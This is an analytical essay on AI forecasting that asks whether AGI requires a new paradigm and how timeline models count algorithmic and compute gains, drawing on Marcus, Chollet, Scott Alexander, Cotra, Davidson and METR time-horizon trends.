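The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules that people can read. His answer in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) was "Probably so." In April 2026, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that "the paradigm has changed."

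Marcus cites the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which includes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, written as conventional if-then rules. He concludes that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM" and that it is better because of its symbolic parts, not scaling.

The leak supports only the first conclusion, because it shows that the rules exist but not how much they contribute. To find out, someone could run the same symbolic code with an older language model and see how much worse the agent becomes. One of Marcus's readers pointed out that developers have surrounded language models with symbolic code almost from the start, including simple text matching to flag problems in GPT-3's output. Shah and colleagues would classify Claude Code as part of the current paradigm, because they include agents and tools. Much of this disagreement is about whether "the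 paradigm" means the language model or the whole product.

François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzle benchmarks that test whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, says that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization" and calls for new ways to evaluate how efficiently systems learn new skills. According to The Decoder, he thinks AI research changed direction in 2024 with test-time adaptation, in which a running system modifies itself to solve a new problem. The first goal of his company, Ndea, is to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic writing of a program that solves a problem.

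Chollet's complaint is therefore narrower than LeCun's. It is about pre-training, so big gains on ARC-AGI from methods that adapt at run time wouldn't refute it. But they would be evidence against any prediction of a plateau in AI that was based on the plateau in pre-training.

### How recent is the common ancestor?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander of the blog *Astral Codex Ten* suggests measuring how new a paradigm is instead of asking whether it is new. He treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent the last common ancestor of a future AGI and today's language models would be. An AGI that used the transformer would be a close relative of today's models, while one that shared only deep learning with them would be more distant.

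Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as LeCun usually say the field went wrong with LLMs or the transformer. On Alexander's tree, the advance these critics are waiting for is therefore about as big as the one that produced today's models.

He uses Lindy's law to estimate how long such an advance might take. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years. He puts the chance of one within three years at 25%.

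The arithmetic is correct under the usual version of the law. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two major advances. If t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next comes within x years is

P = x / (t + x)

With t = 9 and x = 3, P is 3/12, or 25%. In general, P reaches 25% when x is a third of t, the time already elapsed, and 50% when x equals t. The table applies the formula to each landmark on Alexander's list, taking 2026 as the present. Alexander gives figures only for the transformer and deep learning.

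| Last advance of this size | Years ago | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and run-time compute, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Transformer and LLMs, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
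| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 | About 23 years | About 70 years |

The forecast depends heavily on which past advance the forecaster thinks is comparable. Ho and Berg considered it plausible on some tests that reasoning training was as big an advance as the transformer. If it was, another advance of that size could easily come within a year or two. If AGI needs something other than multi-layer neural networks, it would take two decades to reach even a 25% chance of such an advance.

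Using only the time since the last advance also ignores the gaps between earlier advances. Deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, and the transformer came 7 years after deep learning. If such advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, the average gap of 25 years implies an 11% chance of another within three years, while the more recent 7-year gap implies 35%. Alexander's 25% is within this range, but two gaps are far too few to estimate the rate reliably.

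He thinks the law probably overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI systems will increasingly help them. Genewein and colleagues list the opposite possibility, that research gets harder as the field uses up its easier ideas. Shah and colleagues' point about incentives also suggests a longer wait, since most of the new researchers and money are going into current methods.

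A bigger problem is that the formula estimates when an equally important advance will arrive, and that advance may not be the one that leads to AGI. If two or three such advances are necessary, or if the next one solves a different problem, the wait for AGI is longer. Alexander's estimate is a good reply to the claim that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, but it is much weaker as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

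The new paradigm would also have to catch up with the old one. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the big data centres now exist, so a new paradigm could catch up faster. This seems right for a method that runs well on current chips, but a method that had to process its training data one step at a time would use them very badly, as the problems with hidden-state reasoning suggest. Genewein and colleagues add that a new paradigm might only show its value at large scale, and that reaching that scale could require a lot of work with hardware and software designed for something else.

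Alexander has a second argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He argues that developers won't risk much on new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale, and that if LLMs stop improving, developers will spend a few months trying existing ideas until one works. He therefore expects progress to resume from where LLMs stopped, at about the same rate. If he is right, the timing of the next paradigm depends on when LLMs hit a limit, and the age of the transformer is little help in predicting it. The argument assumes that a good enough idea already exists, which people who expect a long delay would dispute.

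His tree works best when each new method descends from a single older one, but AI researchers often combine branches. The Olmo hybrid, for example, replaces most of the attention layers with recurrent ones, which come from a branch older than the transformer. The rest of the model is almost unchanged, so it is still closely related to today's models.

### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

Shah and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Kuhn for the idea of a paradigm shift. In his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn uses "paradigm" to mean both an achievement that scientists in a field treat as a model for their own work, such as Newton's mechanics, and the set of theories, methods and standards they share. Most research consists of solving puzzles within the paradigm. When scientists fail to solve important puzzles for long enough, the field may enter a crisis and eventually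 adopt a new paradigm.

Forecasters usually define a paradigm more simply than Kuhn did, by the parts of an AI system or the way developers train it. For them, a shift happens when a better method replaces the old one. Genewein and colleagues are closer to Kuhn because they consider the research community and expect a shift to follow when current methods reach their limits. Wei's second paradigm, reasoning training, doesn't fit that expectation because it began while next-word prediction was still improving.

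The most important difference is that effective compute requires a neutral standard for comparing methods, because a forecaster has to choose a test on which the old and new methods can compete. Kuhn argued that no completely neutral standard exists for comparing paradigms, because a new paradigm changes which problems scientists care about and what they accept as a solution. If a new AI method were a paradigm shift in Kuhn's full sense, its supporters and critics would disagree about the test, and the compute multiplier would depend on whose test the forecaster used.

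There are already signs that researchers' standards for progress are changing. LeCun says the true property of intelligence is solving problems one wasn't trained to solve, and Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns. Neither would accept a lower loss on web text as evidence of much progress towards AGI. Wei describes an earlier change, in which researchers went from valuing methods that beat a baseline on one benchmark to valuing methods that improve steadily at many tasks with scale. That change is probably closer to Kuhn's idea of a paradigm shift than the invention of the transformer was.

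### How the definitions classify four techniques

Many entries in the table, including every entry for looping, are inferences from each writer's definition. "Inside" means part of the current paradigm, whether or not the writer thinks that paradigm can succeed. For Alexander, the table gives the approximate date of the common ancestor with today's models.

| Definition | Looping | Fixed-state layers | Reasoning training | Continual learning |
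|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Genewein and colleagues | Evolution | Evolution | Inside | Evolution |
| Wei | One-off improvement | One-off improvement | New paradigm, also scaling | Depends on whether it scales |
| LeCun | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Marcus | Inside | Inside | Inside, unless combined with symbolic tools | Unclear |
| Chollet | Inside | Inside | Probably outside | Probably outside |
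| Alexander | 2017 or later | 2017 or later for hybrids, about 2010 for purely recurrent models | 2024 | Depends on the method |

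## How do AI timeline models count algorithmic gains?

AI timeline models convert algorithmic gains into effective compute, then estimate when effective compute will reach some target. Some models assume that algorithms improve with time, others that they improve with research effort or with growth in compute. These assumptions give nearly the same forecast while compute grows at its usual rate, but the forecasts can differby several years if that growth slows. Capabilities have improved faster since 2024. Reasoning models probably explain part of the change, but we can't tell from the data how much.

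### Cotra and Davidson

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her report, Bio Anchors, used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute would be enough to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, then projected when a developer could afford it. Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report that treating compute as the key bottleneck gives forecasters something concrete to measure. Cotra's median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later timeline model.

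In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress lowers the compute requirement every year. The compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, but Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought such figures would overstate progress towards transformative AI. They came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly, whereas nobody could directly reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model, because none existed.

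That caution had a large effect. Even the AlexNet rate, which she considered too fast, gives a 180-fold gain over ten years, while 3× a year gives 59,000-fold. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander says her premises were impressively correct but her conclusion was twenty years too late. Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, so "too late" here means later than newer forecasts.

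Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's model. He defined effective compute in the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software × (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent)

Software is the multiplier from improvements in algorithms since 2020. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, although he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

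In a simple version of his calculation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the four orders of magnitude take 8 years. Modelling human investment in more detail lengthens this to about 12 years. Assuming that AI systems take over part of the research then shortens it to 5, because better software leads to more research, which leads to better software. When he varied all the uncertain numbers together, the median was 3 years.

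In Davidson's model, algorithmic progress depends on research effort, not just on the date. The model leaves out training data, the environments where models practise tasks, and delays between developing a system and using it. It also assumes capabilities improve continuously as research effort grows.

Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors would give with the same training requirements. He assumed that software efficiency was doubling roughly once a year, well below the 3× a year that most later work starts from. The AI Futures Project reports that both compute and algorithms improved faster than he expected, and that updating his model moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

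### Does Davidson's model assume the current paradigm?

Critics say Davidson's forecast depends entirely on the current paradigm reaching AGI. His own summary supports them, since he writes there that AGI comes from "improving and scaling up approaches within the current ML paradigm." In a 2023 talk, he said progress would look like more efficient transformers that can handle longer texts.

Defenders reply that the model assumes much less. Some of its numbers come from the history of deep learning, and it treats compute as an important driver of progress, but it doesn't specify a transformer or next-word prediction. They think it also covers new kinds of reinforcement learning and very different architectures, as long as the gains arrive in steps that roughly follow the historical trend. They accept that it assumes AGI won't need a large, sudden breakthrough.

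The defenders are right that the equations can include a new architecture. Software is a number that multiplies compute, so an architecture worth a factor of 30 would raise that number 30-fold. But the model can't represent an ability that 2020 methods would lack at any scale, because the multiplier would be infinite. It also can't represent a wait of unknown length for a missing idea. For someone who expects such a wait, Davidson's date is an estimate of when compute would be sufficient, not a forecast of AGI.

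Bio Anchors has the same limitation. Cotra has said that she deliberately left out breakthroughs, which she sees as a reason to think her dates are too late. One critic, who thinks breakthroughs are necessary, argues that little of her forecast holds without the assumption that they can be left out. He concedes that with unlimited compute a developer could find a suitable algorithm by simulating evolution, so the multiplier is finite in principle. But this would take so much compute that researchers would almost certainly find the missing ideas first.

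### Multiplying growth rates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also combined compute and algorithmic efficiency in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. But he used a separate category, "unhobbling", for changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has. Examples include chain of thought, training on human feedback, and access to tools.

Counting unhobbling separately makes sense if a forecaster estimates the rate of algorithmic progress from loss on ordinary text, because that measure leaves out most of the benefit of reasoning. But unhobbling has no unit, so the forecaster can't add it to the orders of magnitude of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and has to judge how much further it will take the model. Ho and Berg's conversion would make reasoning worth about one order of magnitude, at least on mathematics and science tests.

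Genewein and colleagues use a rate of 10× a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down), which has no such separate category. They acknowledge that the true rate could be much higher or lower. Over ten years, 10× a year is a factor of 10 billion. They also cite an estimate of 6× for algorithms, and using it instead of 3× would make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger.

They similarly expect better hardware and algorithms to cut the cost of running models on a fixed task by at least 4× a year, even if investment stopped growing.

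Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reaches a similar total from different factors. It guesses that training compute will grow 3.5× a year and that algorithmic progress, including reasoning training, is worth about 4.5× a year, which multiply to about 16×. It also explains why some spending on data doesn't fit into such a product. A developer can keep accumulating training environments by paying thousands of people to build them, much as it can keep buying chips. But the environments don't multiply training compute the way a small set of ideas that makes every FLOP more productive would.

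Multiplying the rates also assumes that changing one wouldn't change the others. This is fairly plausible if most algorithmic progress came from many incremental changes, as Genewein and colleagues say. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of it came from two changes that help more at larger scale. If so, the factor of 3 partly depends on the 1.5 and the 2.5.

### The AI Futures model

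The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a measured trend instead of a comparison with the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The AI Futures Project extrapolates a version of the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is an AI system that could replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff.

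Algorithmic gains enter the model through software efficiency, S, which multiplies training compute. It grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

The parameter β sets how much harder improvements become to find as S grows. If S doubles, keeping the same percentage growth takes 2^β times as much research effort. That effort depends on coding labour, compute for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. AI systems gradually contribute more of the coding and research taste.

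The project's previous model implicitly assumed that improvements didn't get harder to find, so if AI doubled research productivity, software efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding moved the forecast about two years later. Other changes brought the total shift to between three and five years.

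With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for an automated coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, partly because the model assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, rather than treating data as a separate bottleneck. His 80% interval was wide, running from 2027 to 2085.

The model has no separate variable for a new paradigm either. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, wonders whether to include one as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope. He thinks today's methods most plausibly fall short in continual learning and learning from less data. But he suspects that much larger versions of current systems could automate most AI research without these abilities, and that the automated research would soon produce the new paradigms. If he is right, a paradigm change would have less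 effect on when the automated coder arrives than on what happens afterward.

The shape of the trend matters more to his forecast. If time horizons grow exponentially, with his other parameters unchanged, the automated coder arrives in 2034. If each doubling gets easier, it arrives about five years earlier. If growth is exponential but at the faster pace seen since 2024, doubling about every four months, it arrives in 2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* puts the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

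### If compute growth slows

Suppose a target requires a million times today's effective compute, or six orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. If algorithms add 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year and the target takes

6 / log₁₀(15) ≈ 5.1 years

If compute growth falls to 2× a year but algorithms still improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 6× a year and reaching the target takes 7.7 years.

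But the 3× may have come entirely from larger training runs, which increased the advantage of existing algorithms over older ones. In that case the multiplier depends on compute, C, and a multiplier proportional to C^0.68 fits the past equally well, because compute grew 5× a year and 5^0.68 is about 3. If compute only doubles each year, the multiplier grows 1.6× a year, effective compute grows 3.2× a year, and reaching the target takes 11.8 years.

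The table also includes a case where half the algorithmic gain, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from scaling, and another where compute stops growing.

| Growth in compute per year | Gains independent of scale | Half from scaling | Wholly from scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5.1 years | 5.1 years | 5.1 years |
| 2× | 7.7 years | 9.3 years | 11.8 years |
| None | 12.6 years | 25 years | Never |

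The first row is the same in every column, so historical trends are a poor guide to what a slowdown would do. As long as compute grows steadily, a forecaster can't tell from the overall trend how much of the algorithmic gain depends on compute growth. Experiments at several scales, such as those by Gundlach and colleagues, can help.

Algorithms can also depend on compute because researchers need it for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the bottleneck in finding better algorithms, and that adding researchers, human or AI, makes little difference. In their model, the algorithmic multiplier A follows

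dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β again sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training each receive a fixed share of total compute, a slowdown in compute growth affects algorithms as much as it affects training.

With λ/β at 0.68, this gives roughly the same 11.8 years as the last column of the table when compute doubles each year. The two explanations imply different outcomes if compute stops growing. Gains that come only from scaling would stop, but researchers could still run new experiments on a fixed supply of chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, A would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

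If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 according to the model, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is longer, at seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls after the slowdown begins.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose algorithms are nearly the same at every size. Plotted on logarithmic scales, time horizon against compute fitted a straight line well, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it isn't evidence for the assumption that makes the delays so long, which is that experimental compute is the bottleneck in finding algorithms. Their appendix adds research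 labour to the equation, and the delay would be shorter if labour kept growing while compute growth slowed.

Forecasters disagree about when compute growth will slow. Redwood Research expects this by around 2029 because of limits on investment or chip manufacturing, and thinks AI progress might not slow until two or three years later. Epoch AI says the trends behind training growth appear set to continue through 2030. It also reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. Training runs can't grow faster than the chip supply forever, even if developers use a larger share of the chips or train for longer.

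### Progress without more compute

The bottom row of the table is relevant to whether AI systems could improve rapidly through better software alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden summarise the conditions for this with a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. Once AI systems do the research, better software increases research input, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Their median estimate of r is 1.2.

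In the AI Futures Project's formula, which ignores physical limits, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last.

One reason to lower r is Forethought's estimate that algorithmic efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If a forecaster had estimated r from the 7-month doubling time, a crude correction would reduce it from 1.2 to about 0.65. Progress would then slow, with each doubling taking 46% longer than the last.

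However, the size of this correction depends on how much compute the forecaster holds fixed. The 13-month figure is for training runs about 100,000 times smaller than the largest Gundlach and colleagues considered. A developer who already had enough compute for those largest runs in 2017, and never bought more, would have gained the full 21,400× by adopting the methods of 2025. So scale dependence doesn't by itself imply slow progress at a large, fixed level of compute, but it does mean that a developer with fixed compute can't rely on old discoveries becoming more valuable and has to keep finding new ones.

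Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster progress. Larger training runs may make whole groups of algorithms useful for the first time, and researchers may not have explored them yet. A software explosion that started after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might produce many improvements that don't help at 10²⁷. Kokotajlo similarly suspects that if AGI takes longer to arrive, progress afterwards could be extremely fast, because so much compute will have accumulated. These arguments are plausible but have much less evidence behind them than the transformer's scale dependence.

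The same uncertainty affects policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improve 3× a year regardless of scale, a run at the cap would have 59,000 times as much effective compute after a decade, so the agreement would also have to restrict research. If the gains come wholly from scaling, the cap alone would hold capabilities steady.

A different proposal, *AI 2040*, would slow algorithmic progress while training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. If the multiplier is proportional to C^0.68, that growth would raise algorithmic efficiency about 12,000-fold without any new inventions. Forethought adds that large training runs make good ideas easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would be obviously better than an LSTM at today's scale, so it would be very difficult to prevent people from discovering the transformer.

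Forethought thinks reasoning training is probably scale-dependent too, but nobody has measured how its multiplier changes with compute.

### Did reasoning models bend the trend?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. An Epoch analysis of data up to December 2025 found that the best score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, up from 8 before then. Epoch's dashboard now shows a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

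This is fairly good evidence that progress became faster, and the timing fits reasoning models reasonably well. The break in the trend came about five months before their release, but its date is uncertain because only a few models set records each year. The comparison with the 6 points a year for other models is less informative, because ordinary models might have improved faster if developers hadn't moved money and researchers into reasoning.

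A single innovation should also raise the trend once, not make it steeper for years. If effective compute grew 15× a year before 2024 while the index rose 8 points a year, each tenfold increase was worth about 7 points. Ho and Berg's central estimate for reasoning is a gain of about 10×, which would add about 7 points once. But the index rose 14 points a year for two years, which put it 12 points above the old trend.

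By this rough calculation, the first reasoning models account for a little over half of the extra progress. The other 5 points would have to come from later improvements, such as more reinforcement learning, better training environments and longer answers. The split is very uncertain, because Ho and Berg's range of 1× to 100× corresponds to 0 to 14 points.

Kokotajlo thinks the speed-up came largely from developers increasing reinforcement learning from a very small base. In December 2025, he expected progress to return towards its earlier rate once reinforcement learning made up most of training compute. The index hasn't shown such a slowdown so far, so he may be wrong, or developers may not have reached that point. AI help with research is a less likely explanation for the speed-up, since Lifland estimated that it was making software research only about 10% faster.

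METR's time horizons show a larger change. They doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and in May 2025 Redwood Research thought the trend looked surprisingly smooth despite what it called a small paradigm shift to reasoning models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The apparent effect of reasoning therefore depends on the date of the forecast.

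The series also covers only software tasks, whose answers a program can often check, so reasoning training should help with them more than with most work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few long tasks. Kokotajlo points out that the people who set the human times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that the fitting method can lower a model's time horizon when the model improves at some tasks. The trend in time horizons might also speed up without any new method if going from one-week to two-week tasks is easier than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. He leans against this explanation because progress on other benchmarks sped up at about the same time.

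The faster trend is a problem for the model by Whitfill and colleagues, who assume that time horizons have grown at a constant rate and conclude that this rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the growth rate of time horizons rose by a factor of 2.2, as METR's two doubling times suggest, compute growth should have risen from 5× to about 34× a year. Epoch's figures for training compute show no such increase. Something other than total compute must have changed, so slower compute growth may delay progress by less than their model predicts. But if much of the speed-up came from rapid growth in reinforcement learning, developers will need much more total compute to continue it.

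## When should an innovation be counted as scaling?

For forecasting, the most useful rule is to count an innovation as scaling if the extrapolated trend already includes gains of the same kind and size. Other sensible rules give different answers, especially for the transformer and reasoning training. Consistency matters more than the label, because a forecaster who extends a trend that already includes a breakthrough, and then adds another breakthrough on top, can overestimate progress by a factor of a thousand.

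### Five tests

Each of the five tests below captures something people mean by "scaling". The returns test comes from Wei's definition of scaling as sustained improvement along one axis, and the judging test comes from the rules of bets and prediction markets. The predictability, trend and pipeline tests are new. They use ideas from the literature, but none of the forecasters discussed so far proposes them for deciding what counts as scaling.

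Under the predictability test, an innovation counts as scaling if its compute multiplier is finite and researchers can predict it from smaller runs. They would fit scaling laws to the old and new methods, state the multiplier they expect at a larger scale, and check it. A result within a factor of two of the prediction might pass.

An innovation can fail to count as scaling because researchers ran too few experiments. A method that hurts small models and helps large ones would not count if all the test runs were small. Excluding it seems odd, since its gain depends heavily on compute. Published models are little help in checking for this dependence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not analyse whether progress depends on scale, because too few of its starting models covered a wide enough range of training compute.

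A multiplier is also an average over different kinds of text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examines which tokens a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers predicts better than a transformer. According to Ai2, the hybrid's advantage is largest on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on words that depend on keeping track of what is happening, such as who a pronoun refers to. The advantage almost disappears where a text repeats an earlier phrase word for word. A multiplier predicted from one kind of text could therefore be wrong for text with more repetition.

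An innovation passes the trend test if gains of its kind and size helped produce the trend, since the forecaster has then already counted such gains. A new activation function that saves 15% of compute passes easily because many such changes have been made before.

But the test's result can depend on when the trend starts. The newsletter Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Only a trend fitted from 2012 would include the invention of the transformer, so a new architecture that was an equally large advance would pass the test with that start date but fail with a 2020 one. The test can still be used, since the forecaster has to choose a start date anyway and the test makes clear what that choice implies.

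Under the pipeline test, an innovation counts as scaling if developers can use it with their existing chips, data and training process. This matters because developers can use such an innovation in existing data centres straight away.

The best objection is that the pipeline changes to suit whatever works. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, says in a Stanford podcast episode that it would be a real coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on current hardware were also the smartest. He also describes a possible loop in which chipmakers build hardware around the transformer because it works, which makes alternatives harder to explore.

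Engineering can also change whether a method counts as scaling. Linear attention failed the pipeline test in 2020 but would probably pass it now. Dan Fu of Together AI said on the Latent Space podcast (2024) that early versions, from around 2020, needed fewer operations on long texts, but their quality was often poor and they could run slower than ordinary attention on real chips. S4, a state-space model from 2022, had a recurrent design that researchers could rewrite as a convolution, which chips already handled fairly well. Later, the LoLCATs method converted trained transformers with up to 405 billion parameters to linear attention, using 0.4% of the training tokens that earlier conversion methods needed.

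Under the returns test, an innovation counts as scaling if, after developers adopt it, more compute keeps improving the model at a similar rate. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) supports this view, describing scaling laws as "surprisingly portable across changing architectures". It distinguishes the compute in the scaling formula, which it calls logical compute, from the physical resources that supply it. On this account, better algorithms are part of scaling because diminishing returns require developers to keep doubling the efficiency with which they turn resources into logical compute.

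The returns test may be too permissive, though. If scaling laws apply that broadly, almost any method that learns from data will pass. The test would also exclude a method with a much steeper scaling exponent, even though such a method would make extra compute more valuable than ever.

An innovation passes the judging test if independent judges, using a rule written in advance, would agree on how to classify it. It can therefore pass without counting as scaling. The test's weakness is that judges agree most easily on superficial features. Anyone with access to a model's code can check whether it contains attention layers, but this is little help in predicting whether past trends will continue.

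### Counting the same breakthrough twice

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year for ten years. The total gain is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000-fold, which is 4.8 orders of magnitude. If one architecture change supplied 3 of them, everything else supplied 1.8, and the yearly rate without that change was

10^(1.8/10) ≈ 1.5

Someone forecasting the next ten years could combine these numbers in four ways.

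| Forecast | Yearly rate | Separate breakthrough | Total gain, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change of that size | 1.5× | None | 1.8 |
| One such change, listed separately | 1.5× | 3 | 4.8 |
| The past trend continues | 3× | None | 4.8 |
| The past trend continues, plus a breakthrough | 3× | 3 | 7.8 |

The second and third forecasts are the same, because extending the 3× trend already assumes one more change as large as the last one. The fourth assumes two such changes in a decade. That might be right, but the forecaster needs an argument for it other than past progress.

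A forecaster can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by describing a compute-scaling scenario in which no new paradigm arrives but still using a rate of 3× a year. If the scenario rules out another change of that size, the rate should be 1.5× a year.

It is also better to give separate forecasts with and without another advance as big as the transformer, along with their probabilities, than to average them. The formula behind Scott Alexander's estimate gives a 10/(9 + 10), or 53%, chance of such an advance within ten years. Ignoring the possibility of two, the average forecast would be about 3.4 orders of magnitude, but the actual result would be near 1.8 without the advance or 4.8 with it.

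The historical record has the same problem. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer contributed 352× of this, or 72% in orders of magnitude. The other improvements multiply to about 9.5-fold over the eleven years, or only 1.23× a year. At that rate, a decade of smaller improvements plus another change as large as the transformer would give about 2,800-fold. If we instead extended the full 2.1× a year, which already includes the transformer, for a decade and then added the same change, we would get about 600,000-fold.

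However, subtracting the transformer's entire contribution from the algorithmic trend removes too much if its advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with compute. If the reference method is a current transformer, the returns to compute already include that growth, so a forecaster should use the same reference method for both the algorithmic trend and the returns to compute.

### Many small improvements

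One argument for a broad definition of scaling is that AI advances through many small improvements, so there is never a sharp boundary to cross. For example, participants in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, cut the time needed to train a small language model 15-fold with 21 innovations, which affected almost every part of the model and its training. On average, each made training only about 14% faster. After enough changes like these, people might call the result a new architecture even though no single step was a breakthrough.

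Critics reply that technology doesn't usually develop this way. Engineers built cars by combining ideas from other fields, not by improving horses, and cars replaced horses. The critics expect AGI to come from a line of research that is currently out of favour, and they argue that the transformer was also more than a modified version of older networks.

Defenders of continuity can accept the point about designs and still expect performance to improve smoothly. A new design often starts out worse than the established one, and people switch when it becomes slightly better. Early cars were only a little better than horses. Attention was already helping machine translation three years before the transformer. On one chart of language-model losses over time, the slope gets somewhat steeper when the transformer arrives, with no obvious jump.

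The speedrun is weak evidence about frontier models because it trains a small model to a fixed level of performance and can't measure gains that grow with scale. It also measures time, so its results include engineering that makes better use of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with rare architecture changes separated by long periods of refinement.

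These findings are compatible because the transformer's advantage grew with compute, so one large invention could have produced a smooth curve over several years. A smooth curve is therefore a good reason to expect no sudden jump in performance next year, but it is weak evidence that small improvements alone will keep the curve going for another ten years.

### Applying the tests

The table applies the tests to four real innovations and one hypothetical system. Some entries are judgements, particularly for methods that researchers have tried only on small models.

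| Innovation | Multiplier predictable from smaller runs | Already in the trend | Same pipeline | Similar returns to compute | Judges could agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, in 2017 | Only with runs at several scales | Not in trends before 2017 | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Reasoning training | Not when it appeared | Not in pre-training trends, but yes in capability trends since 2024 | Mostly | Yes, with a new use of compute | Yes, if developers disclose their methods |
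| Looped transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden-state reasoning | Unknown | No | No | Unknown | Depends on the rule |
| Continual learner | Probably not | No | No | Unknown | Yes, with a test fixed in advance |

By the pipeline and returns tests, a forecaster could reasonably have called the transformer scaling, even though most people call it a revolution. It ran on the same chips as the LSTM, learned from the same text, and made better use of parallel hardware. Its returns to compute were higher, but not drastically so. With Gundlach and colleagues' original exponents, ten times the compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's reducible loss and about 19% of a transformer's.

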